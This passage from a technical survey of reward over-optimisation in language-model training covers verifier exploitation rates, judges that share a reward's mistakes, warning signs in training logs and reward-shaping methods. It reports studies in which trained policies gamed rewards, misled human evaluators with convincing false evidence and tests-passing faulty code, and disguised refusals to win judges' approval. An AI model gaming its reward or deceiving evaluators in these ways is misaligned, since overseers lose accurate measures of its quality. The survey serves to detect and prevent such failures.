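To track exploitation, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at newly credited criteria, those that the verifier marks as met now but did not mark as met 25 steps earlier:

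exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the verifier newly credits four criteria with weights 5, 3, 1 and 1. All three judges reject the criterion with weight 3 and one of those with weight 1, and two of the three reject the criterion with weight 5. The exploitation rate is (3 + 1)/10, or 40%. A majority rule would have given 90%, so requiring unanimity makes the estimate conservative.

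| Run | Exploitation rate | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak verifier | 39% to 65% | Rising |
| Science, weak verifier | 63% to 75% | Rising |
| Medicine, strong verifier | Between 15% and 21% | None |
| Science, strong verifier | Between 19% and 28% | None |

With the weak verifier, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's reward improved much less and then levelled off. In medical runs with 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter policies, the exploitation rate started at a similar level and also rose by about 25 points, so the problem was not limited to small policies.

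The exploitation rate can rise even if the policy hasn't learned to exploit the verifier. Suppose the verifier's random mistakes produce ten false credits in every interval. If genuine new credits fall from 15 to 5 because the policy has already made the easy improvements, the rate rises from 40% to 67%, even though the verifier is no less accurate. But random mistakes also disappear, so the total number of false credits would stay about the same, and so would the gap between the verifier's reward and the panel's. In the weak-verifier runs that gap grew, so the policies must have been accumulating false credits.

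### Why the panel's plateau was not saturation

In the medical run with the weak verifier, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slowly fell to 0.36. In the science run, it rose from 0.30 to 0.36 and stayed near that level. When Mahmoud and colleagues gave the same policies the rubric along with the question, the panel's reward was 0.75 to 0.83 in medicine and 0.65 to 0.69 in science. The policies could therefore write responses that met many more criteria, and the panel could score them higher, which rules out an evaluator ceiling at the level of the plateau.

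This comparison overstates how much training could improve the policy. A rubric may require a fact that a reasonable answer could leave out, and a policy given the rubric can include it. HealthBench, whose criteria come from physicians, gives firmer evidence. GPT-4.1 graded each checkpoint's answers to 1,000 HealthBench prompts.

| Step | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
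| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The weak-verifier run peaked at step 200 and then declined. Mahmoud and colleagues put the loss at a quarter of the gain, but their scores give about a fifth (0.015 of 0.078). The strong-verifier run started from the same policy, used the same prompts and reached a higher score. Training could therefore still have produced better responses when the weak-verifier run stopped improving, but that run's rising reward no longer led to them, which is decoupling. Each verifier had only one run per field, so chance differences between runs may account for part of the gap.

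The panel grades are also a good source of flaws to plant. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 false credits by cause. In 36% of cases the response met only part of a criterion, in 35% the verifier credited something the response only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a related idea in place of the required one. The proportions were almost the same for both verifiers, although the weak one gave about seven times as many false credits.

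Two other papers use related measures. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the policy every 20 steps on unfamiliar prompts. Its "overclaim fraction" covers all the criteria that the training judge credits and the stronger one rejects, whether or not the credit is new, so it is not comparable with exploitation rates. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks only at outputs that the training reward scores higher than the starting policy's. A separate judge counts how many of them exploit the reward, which shows directly whether the gains in score come from exploitation.

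### What the rubric left out

Panel members using the verifier's rubric can show that the verifier misapplied it, but not that the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore had the same three models compare the final policy with the starting one, this time without a rubric.

In medicine, the judges' preference reversed without the rubric, even when the policy had been trained with the strong verifier. They preferred the final policy on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but the starting policy on 78.4% without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, the final policy scored 1.07 points higher than the starting policy for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower for overall quality.

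The rubrics may explain this, because about 90% of their weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of presentation. Only 9% rewarded it for being correct or for avoiding something undesirable. Over training, responses grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more false claims. Longer responses also met more of the criteria that rewarded added content. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain with a different balance of criteria to test the explanation.

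The size of the reversal depends partly on the judges' instructions. In the rubric-free comparison, judges were told to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. On HealthBench prompts, where responses grew less, the same kind of comparison was much closer. Excluding ties, the majority of judges preferred the starting policy on 57% of prompts. No physicians compared the two policies, so it is unclear which verdict patients or doctors would share. Still, an evaluator who relied on the rubric panel would have considered the strong-verifier run healthy and missed the possible harm. At least one comparison should ask judges about overall quality without showing them the criteria that training rewarded.

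### Judges who share the reward's mistakes

The agreement test assumes that judges usually agree because they are right. Members of the panel in medicine and science agreed with one another on at least 95% of criteria, but their macro-F1 scores against human experts, an accuracy measure that weights passes and failures equally, were only about 80%. GPT-OSS-120B did equally well. The agreement and accuracy figures are not directly comparable, because the experts had graded different responses and experts also disagree among themselves, but they suggest that agreement within the panel overstates its accuracy.

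Optimisation can make this worse by favouring errors that judges overlook. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, they used one reward model trained on ratings for that task and another trained on general chat preferences. For programming, the reward was passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Paid evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program.

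| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41% | 65% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 47% | 70% |
| Programming, simplest tests | +14.3 points | 30% | 48% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The evaluators stayed careful, using the full three minutes on questions and spending slightly longer on programs from the trained policy. But the trained policies made up more convincing evidence for wrong answers, argued for them more consistently, and wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, correctness improved and the policies misled people much less. Better outputs were therefore attainable, and the original signals had decoupled from correctness.

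An agreement test with the same evaluators could have missed this. The programming reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person and another, while true correctness correlated with those verdicts at only 0.49. The reward reproduced human judgement well, including its mistakes. A better test would give a few experts much more time, which the people who established the correct answers also had.

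Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that uses a model's internal activations. It was almost perfect at spotting bad programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but little better than guessing on errors produced by RLHF. Judges could likewise catch every planted flaw while missing the ones that training has favoured.

Judges from different model families can make the same mistakes as the original judge. In the self-judging experiment described above, Zhou found that the judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Judges from the Llama and Gemma families also accepted more of the wrong answers after training. All three judges approved 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44% before training. These policies had to answer without writing out their reasoning, which kept accuracy low. With normal reasoning, accuracy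 was 76% to 88%, and the acceptance rate exceeded it by only 9 to 13 points. Judges are therefore least trustworthy on prompts that the policy usually gets wrong.

The most effective remedy in Zhou's tests was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the policy's. This cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to 1%. A judge that has solved the problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake. The method needs a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that is easy to compare, so it suits mathematics better than essays or medical advice.

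Reading the responses sometimes reveals a problem that every judge has missed. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to imitate it. When the smaller judges scored responses without reasoning first, the training reward climbed to its maximum while the gold score eventually fell, as usual in decoupling. When they reasoned first, the gold score rose too. But the researchers read more than 100 outputs from one policy trained with these reasoning judges and found that it consistently refused the user's request and added text that led judges to rate the refusal highly.

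GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, also misjudged this policy, preferring it to a Gemini baseline in about 90% of creative writing comparisons. All the agreement rates would have been high, and the value-at-score curve would have risen. A person who read a few dozen top-scoring responses would have noticed the refusals immediately.

People don't reliably catch subtler errors. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found in a persuasion experiment that participants rated AI advisers as more persuasive and reliable than human ones. Human persuaders benefited most clearly from arguing for the truth, so an AI's persuasiveness was a poorer guide than a human's to whether it was right.

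Known answers are the best protection where they exist, and a control run that rewards correct answers directly can show whether the reward caused a plateau. Wang trained two policies on school mathematics against several judges. The judges accepted more and more answers, but accuracy on new problems did not detectably improve. Rewarding correct answers instead raised the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges' approval had decoupled from correctness. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy gained 2.2 points (95% interval −1.5 to 5.9). Its plateau might have come from the judges or from its own limits, and 150 training steps were not enough to tell which.

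## Warning signs in training logs, and which failures they confuse

Collecting independent judgments at every checkpoint is slow and expensive, so teams also watch for warning signs they can compute during a run. Some need only the training log, while others need a small stream of true values or extra passes through the policy. A warning sign can separate saturation from decoupling only if it behaves differently under the two, but most appear whenever the signal rises and true value does not, which happens in both cases.

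### Rolling correlation

The most direct check is whether the responses with a higher signal are also the better ones. *Better Call Reward* logged both the signal and the true reward for every response in training and computed their correlation over a moving window:

rolling correlation = corr(signal, true reward) over the latest 128 responses

According to the study, the correlation should be near 1 in a healthy run and drift towards zero or below once the signal stops tracking quality. The study's signal was a fixed formula that counted citations, legal terms and words, not a trained reward model. The policy answered yes-or-no legal questions, so a program could check each answer. Over about 15,000 scored responses, the signal climbed while the true reward stayed flat, and the correlation hovered around zero, ending at −0.020. With 128 independent responses the standard error is about 0.09,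 so this final value is indistinguishable from zero.

Saturation would also bring the correlation close to zero, because true value would hardly vary. For example, suppose the signal has a standard deviation of 1 within the window, and the judge that supplies the true values makes random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Situation | True value of a response | Correlation | Spread of measured true values |
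|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Equal to the signal | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| Saturated | 10 + 0.05 × signal | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Decoupled | 0.05 × signal + unrelated differences with standard deviation 1 | 0.04 | 1.12 |

In the saturated row, the signal still ranks every response correctly. With a perfect judge the correlation would be 1, but here the judge's errors are much larger than the differences in value between responses, which lowers the correlation. One window of 128 responses is too small to distinguish a correlation of 0.10 from one of 0.04.

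The last column does separate the two cases, and logging it takes no extra work. If the measured true values vary no more than the judge's errors, which an evaluator can estimate by having the judge grade some responses twice, there is little real difference between responses left for the signal to rank. The evaluator should compute the spread within each prompt, because otherwise differences in difficulty between prompts will inflate it.

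A small spread in reward can also mean that the responses are uniformly bad. The legal study scored a correct answer +1, a wrong one −1 and a missing one 0. The starting policy answered 50% of held-out questions correctly and 40% wrongly, and gave no answer in the required format to the other 10%. After training, these shares were about 7%, 4% and 89%. The standard deviation of the true reward fell from 0.94 to 0.33, as it might under saturation, although the policy had become almost useless.

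### The regret gap

The same study defines a regret gap, which measures how much of the gain in signal has no matching gain in true value:

regret gap = [signal now − signal at start] − α · [true reward now − true reward at start]

All four terms are smoothed averages. The constant α converts true reward into signal points. It is the slope of signal against true reward over the first 10% of training, when the study assumes the two rise together. In the legal run the gap was noisy, reaching almost 2 at times and ending at 1.097.

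The regret gap cannot separate saturation from decoupling, because it uses only average signal and average true value. Worlds A and B in the earlier example have the same averages at every n, although A has saturated and B has decoupled. From n = 1 to n = 4, average signal rises by 0.71 and average true value by 0.40, so α, the ratio of these gains, is about 1.78. By n = 256, the gains are 2.31 and 0.58, and the regret gap is 2.31 − 1.78 × 0.58 = 1.28 in both worlds.

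The choice of warm-up period can also make the measure unreliable. In the legal run, the study fitted α to the first 10% of training, about 47 steps, when the signal and true value were supposed to rise together. Between steps 15 and 45, however, the signal rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. If true value barely changes during the warm-up, α mostly reflects noise. An evaluator should therefore confirm that true value rises in that period before relying on the gap.

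### What points to decoupling in the legal run

The stronger evidence in *Better Call Reward* is that accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2% on 320 held-out questions, a drop large enough to mean there was plenty of headroom. The policy went from right to wrong on 141 of the questions and from wrong to right on only 4.

This collapse was hard to see in the true reward curve, which stayed nearly flat. The average reward, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, went from 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10 before training to about 0.07 − 0.04 = 0.03 afterwards. Guessing on yes-or-no questions and not answering at all both average close to zero, so the curve looked like a plateau. Separate curves for correct, wrong and missing answers would have shown the collapse.

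The logs also suggest how it happened. The formula rewarded extra length up to about 308 words, but the generation limit was 256 tokens, too few for 308 words. Average length rose from 136 tokens at step 5 to about 250 in the second half of training. The prompt asked for the answer on the last line, where the limit could cut it off.

The policy may therefore have kept its ability to answer. When it gave an answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training, but only about 35 responses contained an answer. The study did not include a test with a higher limit, which would show how many answers were missing only because the response was cut off. It also trained only one model with one random seed. This is still decoupling, because under the limit used, the signal favoured responses without an answer over the usable ones the policy had given before.

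The study included another warning sign, a score from 0 to 1 for how much a response looks like a lawyer's work. The score depended almost entirely on length, which the signal also rewarded. Training raised the average score from 0.84 to 0.98, with nearly all responses scoring close to 0.98 whether or not they were correct. A warning sign that depends on the same features as the signal rises along with it, so it provides no independent check.

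### Loss plateaus and falling evaluation scores

Companies that train models for many customers on shared hardware would like to stop unproductive runs automatically. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared several rules for doing so. All of the runs were simulated by a program that generated training loss and evaluation score curves without training a language model.

In the main test, 80% of the jobs were RLHF runs. In 60% of those, the evaluation score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. In the rest, the score kept rising, with some noise. One rule stopped a run when its training loss improved by less than 2% over three checkpoints. It caught 38.3% of the over-optimised runs and stopped 24.7% of the healthy ones.

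Of the runs that the loss-plateau rule stopped, 57.0% were over-optimised. Stopping every RLHF run at a fixed point did equally well, at 57.1%, so a loss plateau gave essentially no information about which RLHF runs had gone wrong. The plateau rule's false-positive rate of 24.7% also makes it look better than it was, because the healthy runs must include other kinds of fine-tuning job. If they were all RLHF runs, stopping every RLHF run would have given a false-positive rate of 100%, not 64.5%.

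The simulator guaranteed this weakness by making the loss level off at about the same time in healthy and over-optimised runs. The experiment shows what follows if real losses behave that way, but not whether they do. Zhang, Sun and colleagues say the main missing test is to replay the rules on real training records.

Their preferred rule stops a run after two consecutive falls in the evaluation score. It caught 99.3% of the over-optimised runs and stopped only 1.5% of the healthy ones. The rule needs a regular outside measure of true value, so it takes more work than reading the loss. It is also less effective when evaluations are noisy: it caught 88.9% of over-optimised runs when the noise in each evaluation had a standard deviation of 0.05, and 69.6% when the standard deviation was 0.12.

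The simulation had no RLHF runs that levelled off and stayed flat, so it did not test the rule on saturation. A calculation suggests that the rule would often stop such runs. If true value is constant and the evaluation errors are independent, any order of the scores is equally likely, so three consecutive scores show two falls with probability 1/6. The chance of two consecutive falls somewhere on the plateau is 7/24 (29%) over four evaluations and 52% over six.

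Stopping a saturated run does little harm, but it would be a mistake to treat the alarm as proof of over-optimisation and train a new reward model. An evaluator should first compare the best and latest checkpoints on a larger set of fresh prompts to see whether the fall is real.

### The self-internalisation gap

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign for rubric rewards that needs no outside judge. It compares how likely the policy is to write the same response with and without the rubric in its prompt. At each checkpoint, they gave the policy the rubric and sampled ten responses to each of 300 prompts. They then had the same policy compute the probability of each response under both conditions:

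gap = average of [log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it]

The gap is normally negative because the policy wrote the responses with the rubric in view. If the average log-probability per token is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, the gap is −0.3, and a typical token is about 74% as likely without the rubric. As the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing the rubric, the gap should close towards zero. With its sign reversed, the gap estimates a KL divergence per token between the policy with the rubric and the policy without it.

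In the four main runs from the previous section, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97. Two quantities that both improve early in a run will correlate strongly anyway, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. The training verifier's reward peaked at or near the final checkpoint every time, including in the weak-verifier runs, where the panel's reward had peaked much earlier.

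The match also held for larger policies trained with the weak verifier in medicine. For the 14-billion-parameter policy, the gap and the panel's reward both peaked at step 200. For the 32-billion-parameter policy, the gap peaked at step 325 and the panel's reward at step 400. Across the three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% of the panel's reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping where the training reward was highest. The benefit was therefore modest by the panel's measure, although stopping earlier also saves computing time.

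Mahmoud and colleagues checked two ways the gap might mislead. It could close because the responses written with the rubric were getting worse, but the panel's scores for those responses stayed high and steady in both weak-verifier runs. It could also close because responses were getting longer and more formulaic, but responses lengthened more under the weak verifiers, where the gap stalled, than under the strong ones, where it kept closing.

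The gap marks a stopping point because it shows when the policy has stopped learning to do without the rubric what it does with it. It can't identify the cause, because it is calculated without either the signal or the true value. The policy may have nothing left to learn from the rubric, the verifier may be reinforcing other behaviour by giving credit wrongly, or the learning rate may be too low.

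The gap's distance from zero offers a hint. When the gap is close to zero, the policy already writes much as it would with the rubric, so the rubric can add little. When it stalls well below zero, the policy still writes differently than it would with the rubric, but log-probabilities cannot show whether the rubric makes the responses better. An evaluator has to grade the responses written with the rubric to find that out, and the panel that did so found them much better. The exploitation rate from the previous section can then show whether the verifier is giving false credit.

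The gap also doesn't reveal faults in the rubric itself. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the gap kept closing until the end of training, although judges who did not see the rubric mostly preferred the starting policy's answers. The policy was learning to satisfy the rubric, which made its answers worse by those judges' standards.

### Hidden-state similarity

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, a vector called its hidden state. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, tested whether hidden states can be used to identify over-optimised responses. For each of 100 prompts, they sorted the policy's responses by hand into eight over-optimised and eight normal ones. They averaged the last-layer hidden states of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model over each response and compared the averages by cosine similarity,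 which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

| Responses compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Two over-optimised | 0.67 |
| Two normal | 0.75 |
| One of each | 0.45 |

Over-optimised responses clearly differ from normal ones, but they are no more similar to each other than normal responses are, so a general rise in similarity would not be a useful warning sign. An evaluator could instead check whether new responses are closer to known bad examples or to known good ones. This requires labelled examples, so someone must already have recognised the problem, and the check might miss a new way of exploiting the reward that doesn't resemble the old one. Measuring distance from the starting policy's responses can't replace this check, because successful training also changes what the policy writes.

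Hidden states for the same response also change as the policy trains, so an evaluator should run old and new responses through one frozen model. Otherwise the comparison mixes changes in the responses with changes in the model.

Huang and colleagues mention another symptom. Late in training, the reward model often gives nearly identical scores to all responses in a group, as the responses become more alike. This leaves GRPO with little or nothing to learn from. The shrinking spread of scores looks the same whether the policy has settled on good answers or on one exploit.

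### High return, low success

Some teams track the reward alongside a plain measure of success. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had language models write reward functions for small agents, mostly in grid worlds with tasks such as finding a key and opening a door. Their rule raised an alarm if the average reward was above 0.5 while the agent succeeded in fewer than 20% of attempts. They call the rule an "operational heuristic", not proof of reward hacking.

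The rule works as intended on one reward function that gave the agent 0.02 points for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles, collecting a high reward but completing the task only about 5% of the time. The rule would not flag a saturated run with a high success rate, so it can distinguish that case from decoupling, which the regret gap and the loss cannot do.

This warning sign can still be a false alarm. An agent may earn rewards for real intermediate steps before it has learned to finish the task, or the task may be too hard for it. On one grid-world task, no method succeeded more than 0.8% of the time, even with rewards written by people. In simulated running tasks, the software had no definition of success and recorded every attempt as a failure, so the alarm went off in every round. The language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward.

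When Wang, Tang and colleagues removed the rule on a task called KeyCorridor, success rose from 71% to 100%. This suggests that the rule's false alarms were doing harm, but each figure comes from only three runs, and differences this large can evidently arise by chance. Removing a different rule lowered success from 71% to 18%, even though that rule could never have raised an alarm because the trial runs were too short.

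The thresholds don't carry over to RLHF either. Reward model scores have no natural zero, so an average of 0.5 has no fixed meaning. An evaluator could instead raise an alarm when the signal is well above the starting policy's on the same prompts but the share of tasks completed has not risen. The evaluator would also need to check for saturation, because a policy that already completed nearly every task would trigger the alarm too.

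### Comparing the warning signs

| Warning sign | Cost | What it detects | What it confuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling correlation | A true value for each logged response | The signal no longer predicts measured quality | Decoupling with saturation, if differences in value are smaller than the judge's errors |
| Regret gap | Regular averages of true value, plus a sound warm-up period | The signal has gained more than true value | Decoupling with saturation |
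| Loss plateau | Almost none | The training loss has stopped improving | Over-optimised runs with healthy ones |
| Two consecutive falls in evaluation score | Regular outside evaluation | A probable decline in true value | A real decline with noise on a saturated plateau |
| Self-internalisation gap | Ten extra responses per prompt and two scoring passes, but no outside judge | The policy has stopped absorbing the rubric | Saturation with verifier errors and stalled training; it also misses faults in the rubric |
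| Hidden-state similarity | Labelled examples and passes through a frozen model | Responses resemble known over-optimised ones | Over-optimisation with harmless changes in style; it can miss new exploits |
| High return, low success | A reliable success measure | Reward without completed tasks | Decoupling with partial progress, tasks beyond the policy and missing success data |

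## Capping or bending the reward, and what the result reveals

A developer can learn more by changing the shape of the reward and training again than by monitoring a run for warning signs. In reward shaping, the policy trains on a function of the reward model's score instead of the score itself. A hard cap, or clipping, lowers any score above a bound to that bound. Min-max scaling maps the lowest score in a sample to 0 and the highest to 1. A concave bend flattens gradually, so each further point of score adds less reward than the last.

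### The bet behind a cap

All three methods limit the reward for high scores, which makes sense only if high scores are worth less than they seem. The percentile model that Zhang, Wang and colleagues used for ranking errors shows what a developer could gain or lose from such a limit. Here, true values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the reward ranks the bottom 90% of responses correctly. The table gives the average true value under very strong optimisation, with and without a cap at the 90th percentile of scores.

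| Top tenth of scores | No cap | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked correctly | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| All equally good (saturated) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Ranked at random (decoupled) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Ranked in reverse (decoupled) | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The capped policy spreads over the whole top tenth, because all those responses now earn the same reward. That raises true value only if, within that tenth, higher scores went to worse responses. If the top tenth was ranked correctly, the cap discards useful information. In the two middle rows the cap leaves true value unchanged, so that result cannot distinguish saturation from this kind of decoupling. The cap still holds the policy at log 10 = 2.3 nats from its starting point, while the uncapped policy keeps drifting further away.

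Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, measured how much is lost by capping a trusted signal. They used a reward model to steer an 8-billion-parameter model's choice of words, then scored the output with the same reward model, so the signal and the true value were identical by construction. With one steering method, the average score was 2.95 without steering, 3.10 with the raw reward and 2.96 with a capped reward, so the cap erased nearly the whole gain. With another method, the cap made little difference (3.29 capped, 3.26 uncapped). They attribute the loss to the cap treating excellent and merely acceptable responses alike.

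### A bend derived from "sample responses judged good"

A concave bend keeps some distinction between high scores. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived one from a simple goal: draw responses from the starting policy, but only ones that a person would judge good. By Bayes' rule, those responses have the distribution

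π(y|x, good) = π_start(y|x) · P(good|x, y) / P(good|x)

The optimal policy under a KL penalty weights each response's starting probability by e^(reward/β). If the reward is log P(good|x, y) and β = 1, this policy matches the starting distribution conditioned on the response being good. A smaller β makes the standard stricter, and a larger β makes it looser. At β = 0.5, the policy weights each response by the square of P(good|x, y), as if the response had to pass two independent judgements.

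A response counts as good if people would prefer it to a reference response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of that is sigmoid(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference's score. The result is the log-sigmoid-centred transformation:

reward = log sigmoid(r − r_ref)

Suppose people prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Their raw scores are 4.6 and 6.9 points above the reference. At β = 1, optimising the raw score multiplies the odds of the better response, relative to the other, by e^2.3, or about 10. Optimising the transformed reward multiplies them by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. The transformation makes little difference for poor responses. If people prefer one response 1% of the time and another 10% of the time, the factor is 11 with the raw score and 10 with the transformed one.

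Wang, Nagpal and colleagues give two reasons for ignoring the step from 99% to 99.9%. If the reference is already good, a person would see little difference between the two responses, which is saturation. A learned reward model also probably can't tell them apart reliably, in which case its high scores have decoupled from quality. The same formula could help with either problem, so its success doesn't show which one was present.

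The reference determines where the bend begins. For helpfulness, they used the 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores on each prompt. They sampled 64 responses per prompt and trained two small predictors, one for the mean score and one for the standard deviation, which let them estimate any percentile. If a prompt's scores are normal with a standard deviation of 2 points, the 85th percentile lies about 2.1 points above the mean. The reward then rises by 0.89 per point of score for an average response, but by only 0.01 for a typical best-of-1,000 winner. For harmlessness, the reference was a refusal such as "I can't answer that".

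They trained a small PaLM 2 policy with PPO at many strengths of KL penalty. Two judges compared the trained policies with the starting policy: a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and a PaLM 2 model given only instructions. Under both judges, the transformed reward gave better results than the raw reward at every KL. Centring alone made no difference, as expected, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt does not change the optimal policy. The log-sigmoid without centring did worse than the raw score because the reward then levelled off at a different quality on each prompt.

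If the raw score equalled true value, the optimal policy for the raw score would have the highest average true value of any policy at the same KL, so bending the reward couldn't improve on it. A gain from bending at equal KL therefore means that true value isn't proportional to the score, or that training fell short of the optimum.

### Preference As Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, whose latest version dates from November 2026, compared several shaping methods and drew two design rules from the results. The reward should be bounded, and it should rise quickly at first and then level off gradually. Their own method, Preference As Reward, follows both:

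reward = sigmoid(r − r_ref)

Here r_ref is the score of a response from the starting policy, and by default the method averages the sigmoid over ten such responses. The reward is the reward model's estimate of how often the new response would beat one from the starting policy. The table shows how much an extra point of score adds to the reward under each scheme.

| Score relative to reference | Raw | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
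|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| −2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The sigmoid and log-sigmoid flatten in almost the same way at high scores, but the log-sigmoid has no lower bound. It gives a response 20 points below the reference a reward of about −20, while the sigmoid gives it about 0.

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass through about 33,000 prompts. The reward model picked the better response in about 70% of test pairs. They then had DeepSeek-V3 compare each policy's responses with the starting model's, and corrected the results for response length.

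| Reward | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Clipping | 0% |
| Log-sigmoid-centred | 47.6% |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid (Preference As Reward) | 70.8% |

The raw score had clearly decoupled from response quality. One policy trained on that score was asked for slides about chip design in aerospace and strung technical and poetic words together into nonsense. Another was asked to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, but described Caribbean beaches at length and gave no comparison.

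Clipping also bounds the reward, yet it did as badly as the raw score, so a bound alone isn't enough. Min-max scaling came within four points of the sigmoid. But when Fu and colleagues trained for a second pass, its win rate fell while the sigmoid's held up. Min-max scaling is also sensitive to outliers. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 spread evenly from 0 to 1, but if a fifth response scores 100, the other four land between 0 and 0.03.

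These win rates come from the end of training, so they exaggerate the sigmoid's benefit. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid has a limited effect on the win rate of the best checkpoint. Most of the 70-point gap exists because the raw run had collapsed by then and the sigmoid run hadn't, and a developer who stopped the raw run in time could have avoided much of the loss. The main benefit of the sigmoid is that it gives developers a longer period in which they can safely stop training.

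A plateau in the shaped reward is not evidence that true value has saturated, because a sigmoid levels off at high scores whatever happens to true value. Stopping at that plateau, as some researchers suggest, is convenient, but an evaluator should plot the raw score and true value instead.

### Other models and algorithms

In a second set of experiments, Fu and colleagues compared the sigmoid with the raw score on four models and three reinforcement learning algorithms: PPO and advantage actor-critic (A2C), which use a critic, and GRPO, which doesn't. GPT-5-nano judged each trained model's responses against those of its starting model on 256 test prompts.

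| Model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Raw declines; sigmoid keeps improving | Raw falls to 40%; sigmoid stays near 74% | Both stable |
| Gemma2-9B | Raw falls to 0%; sigmoid stable | Raw falls to 0%; sigmoid improves slightly | Both decline slightly late in training |
| Llama3.1-8B | Raw collapses; sigmoid stays above 60% | Both stable | Raw falls from 68% to 52%; sigmoid ends near 62% |
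| Qwen3-4B-Base | Both improve gradually | Both stable, with little improvement | Raw ends at 84%; sigmoid at 81% |

The sigmoid helped most in runs with a critic. With GRPO, it clearly helped only on Llama. On Qwen, the raw score finished three points ahead, which is within the noise for 256 prompts.

Two of the paper's authors also judged 200 responses from a policy trained with the sigmoid. They gave the policy win rates of 70.0% and 71.5%, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%. That supports the automatic judge, although the check didn't include policies trained on the raw score.

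In several of the collapses, the reward score fell along with the win rate. With A2C on Gemma2-2B, the raw score first rose from about 4.5 to 5.5 while the win rate declined, as in decoupling. The score then dropped to about 1.7, and the win rate fell further. A policy exploiting its reward keeps a high score, so this second stage was a breakdown of training. The sigmoid therefore also prevented a failure that was neither saturation nor decoupling.

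### What reshaping cannot change

Applying a strictly increasing function, such as the sigmoid or log-sigmoid, to the score leaves the order of responses unchanged. Best-of-n on a single prompt therefore picks the same response with or without either function, so neither can improve the result.

In reinforcement learning, bending the reward changes how strongly the policy favours one response over another, but not which one it favours. Suppose a padded answer has a true value of 0 and a learned reward 4 points above the reference, while a sound answer has a true value of 1 and a learned reward 3 points above the reference. The starting policy produces both equally often. The table shows the average true value of the optimal policy.

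| Reward | β = 0.2 | β = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.007 | Almost 0 |
| Log-sigmoid | 0.46 | Almost 0 |
| Hard cap at 2 points | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Corrected ranking | Almost 1 | Almost 1 |

At β = 0.2, bending the reward prevents nearly all the damage. But the policy is still slightly more likely to give the padded answer, and enough optimisation brings the failure back, so an evaluator would be wrong to treat the rise from 0.007 to 0.46 as a repair. A hard cap gives the two answers equal reward, which only restores the starting policy's proportions. Only correcting the ranking, for example by relabelling, gets the value of the sound answer.

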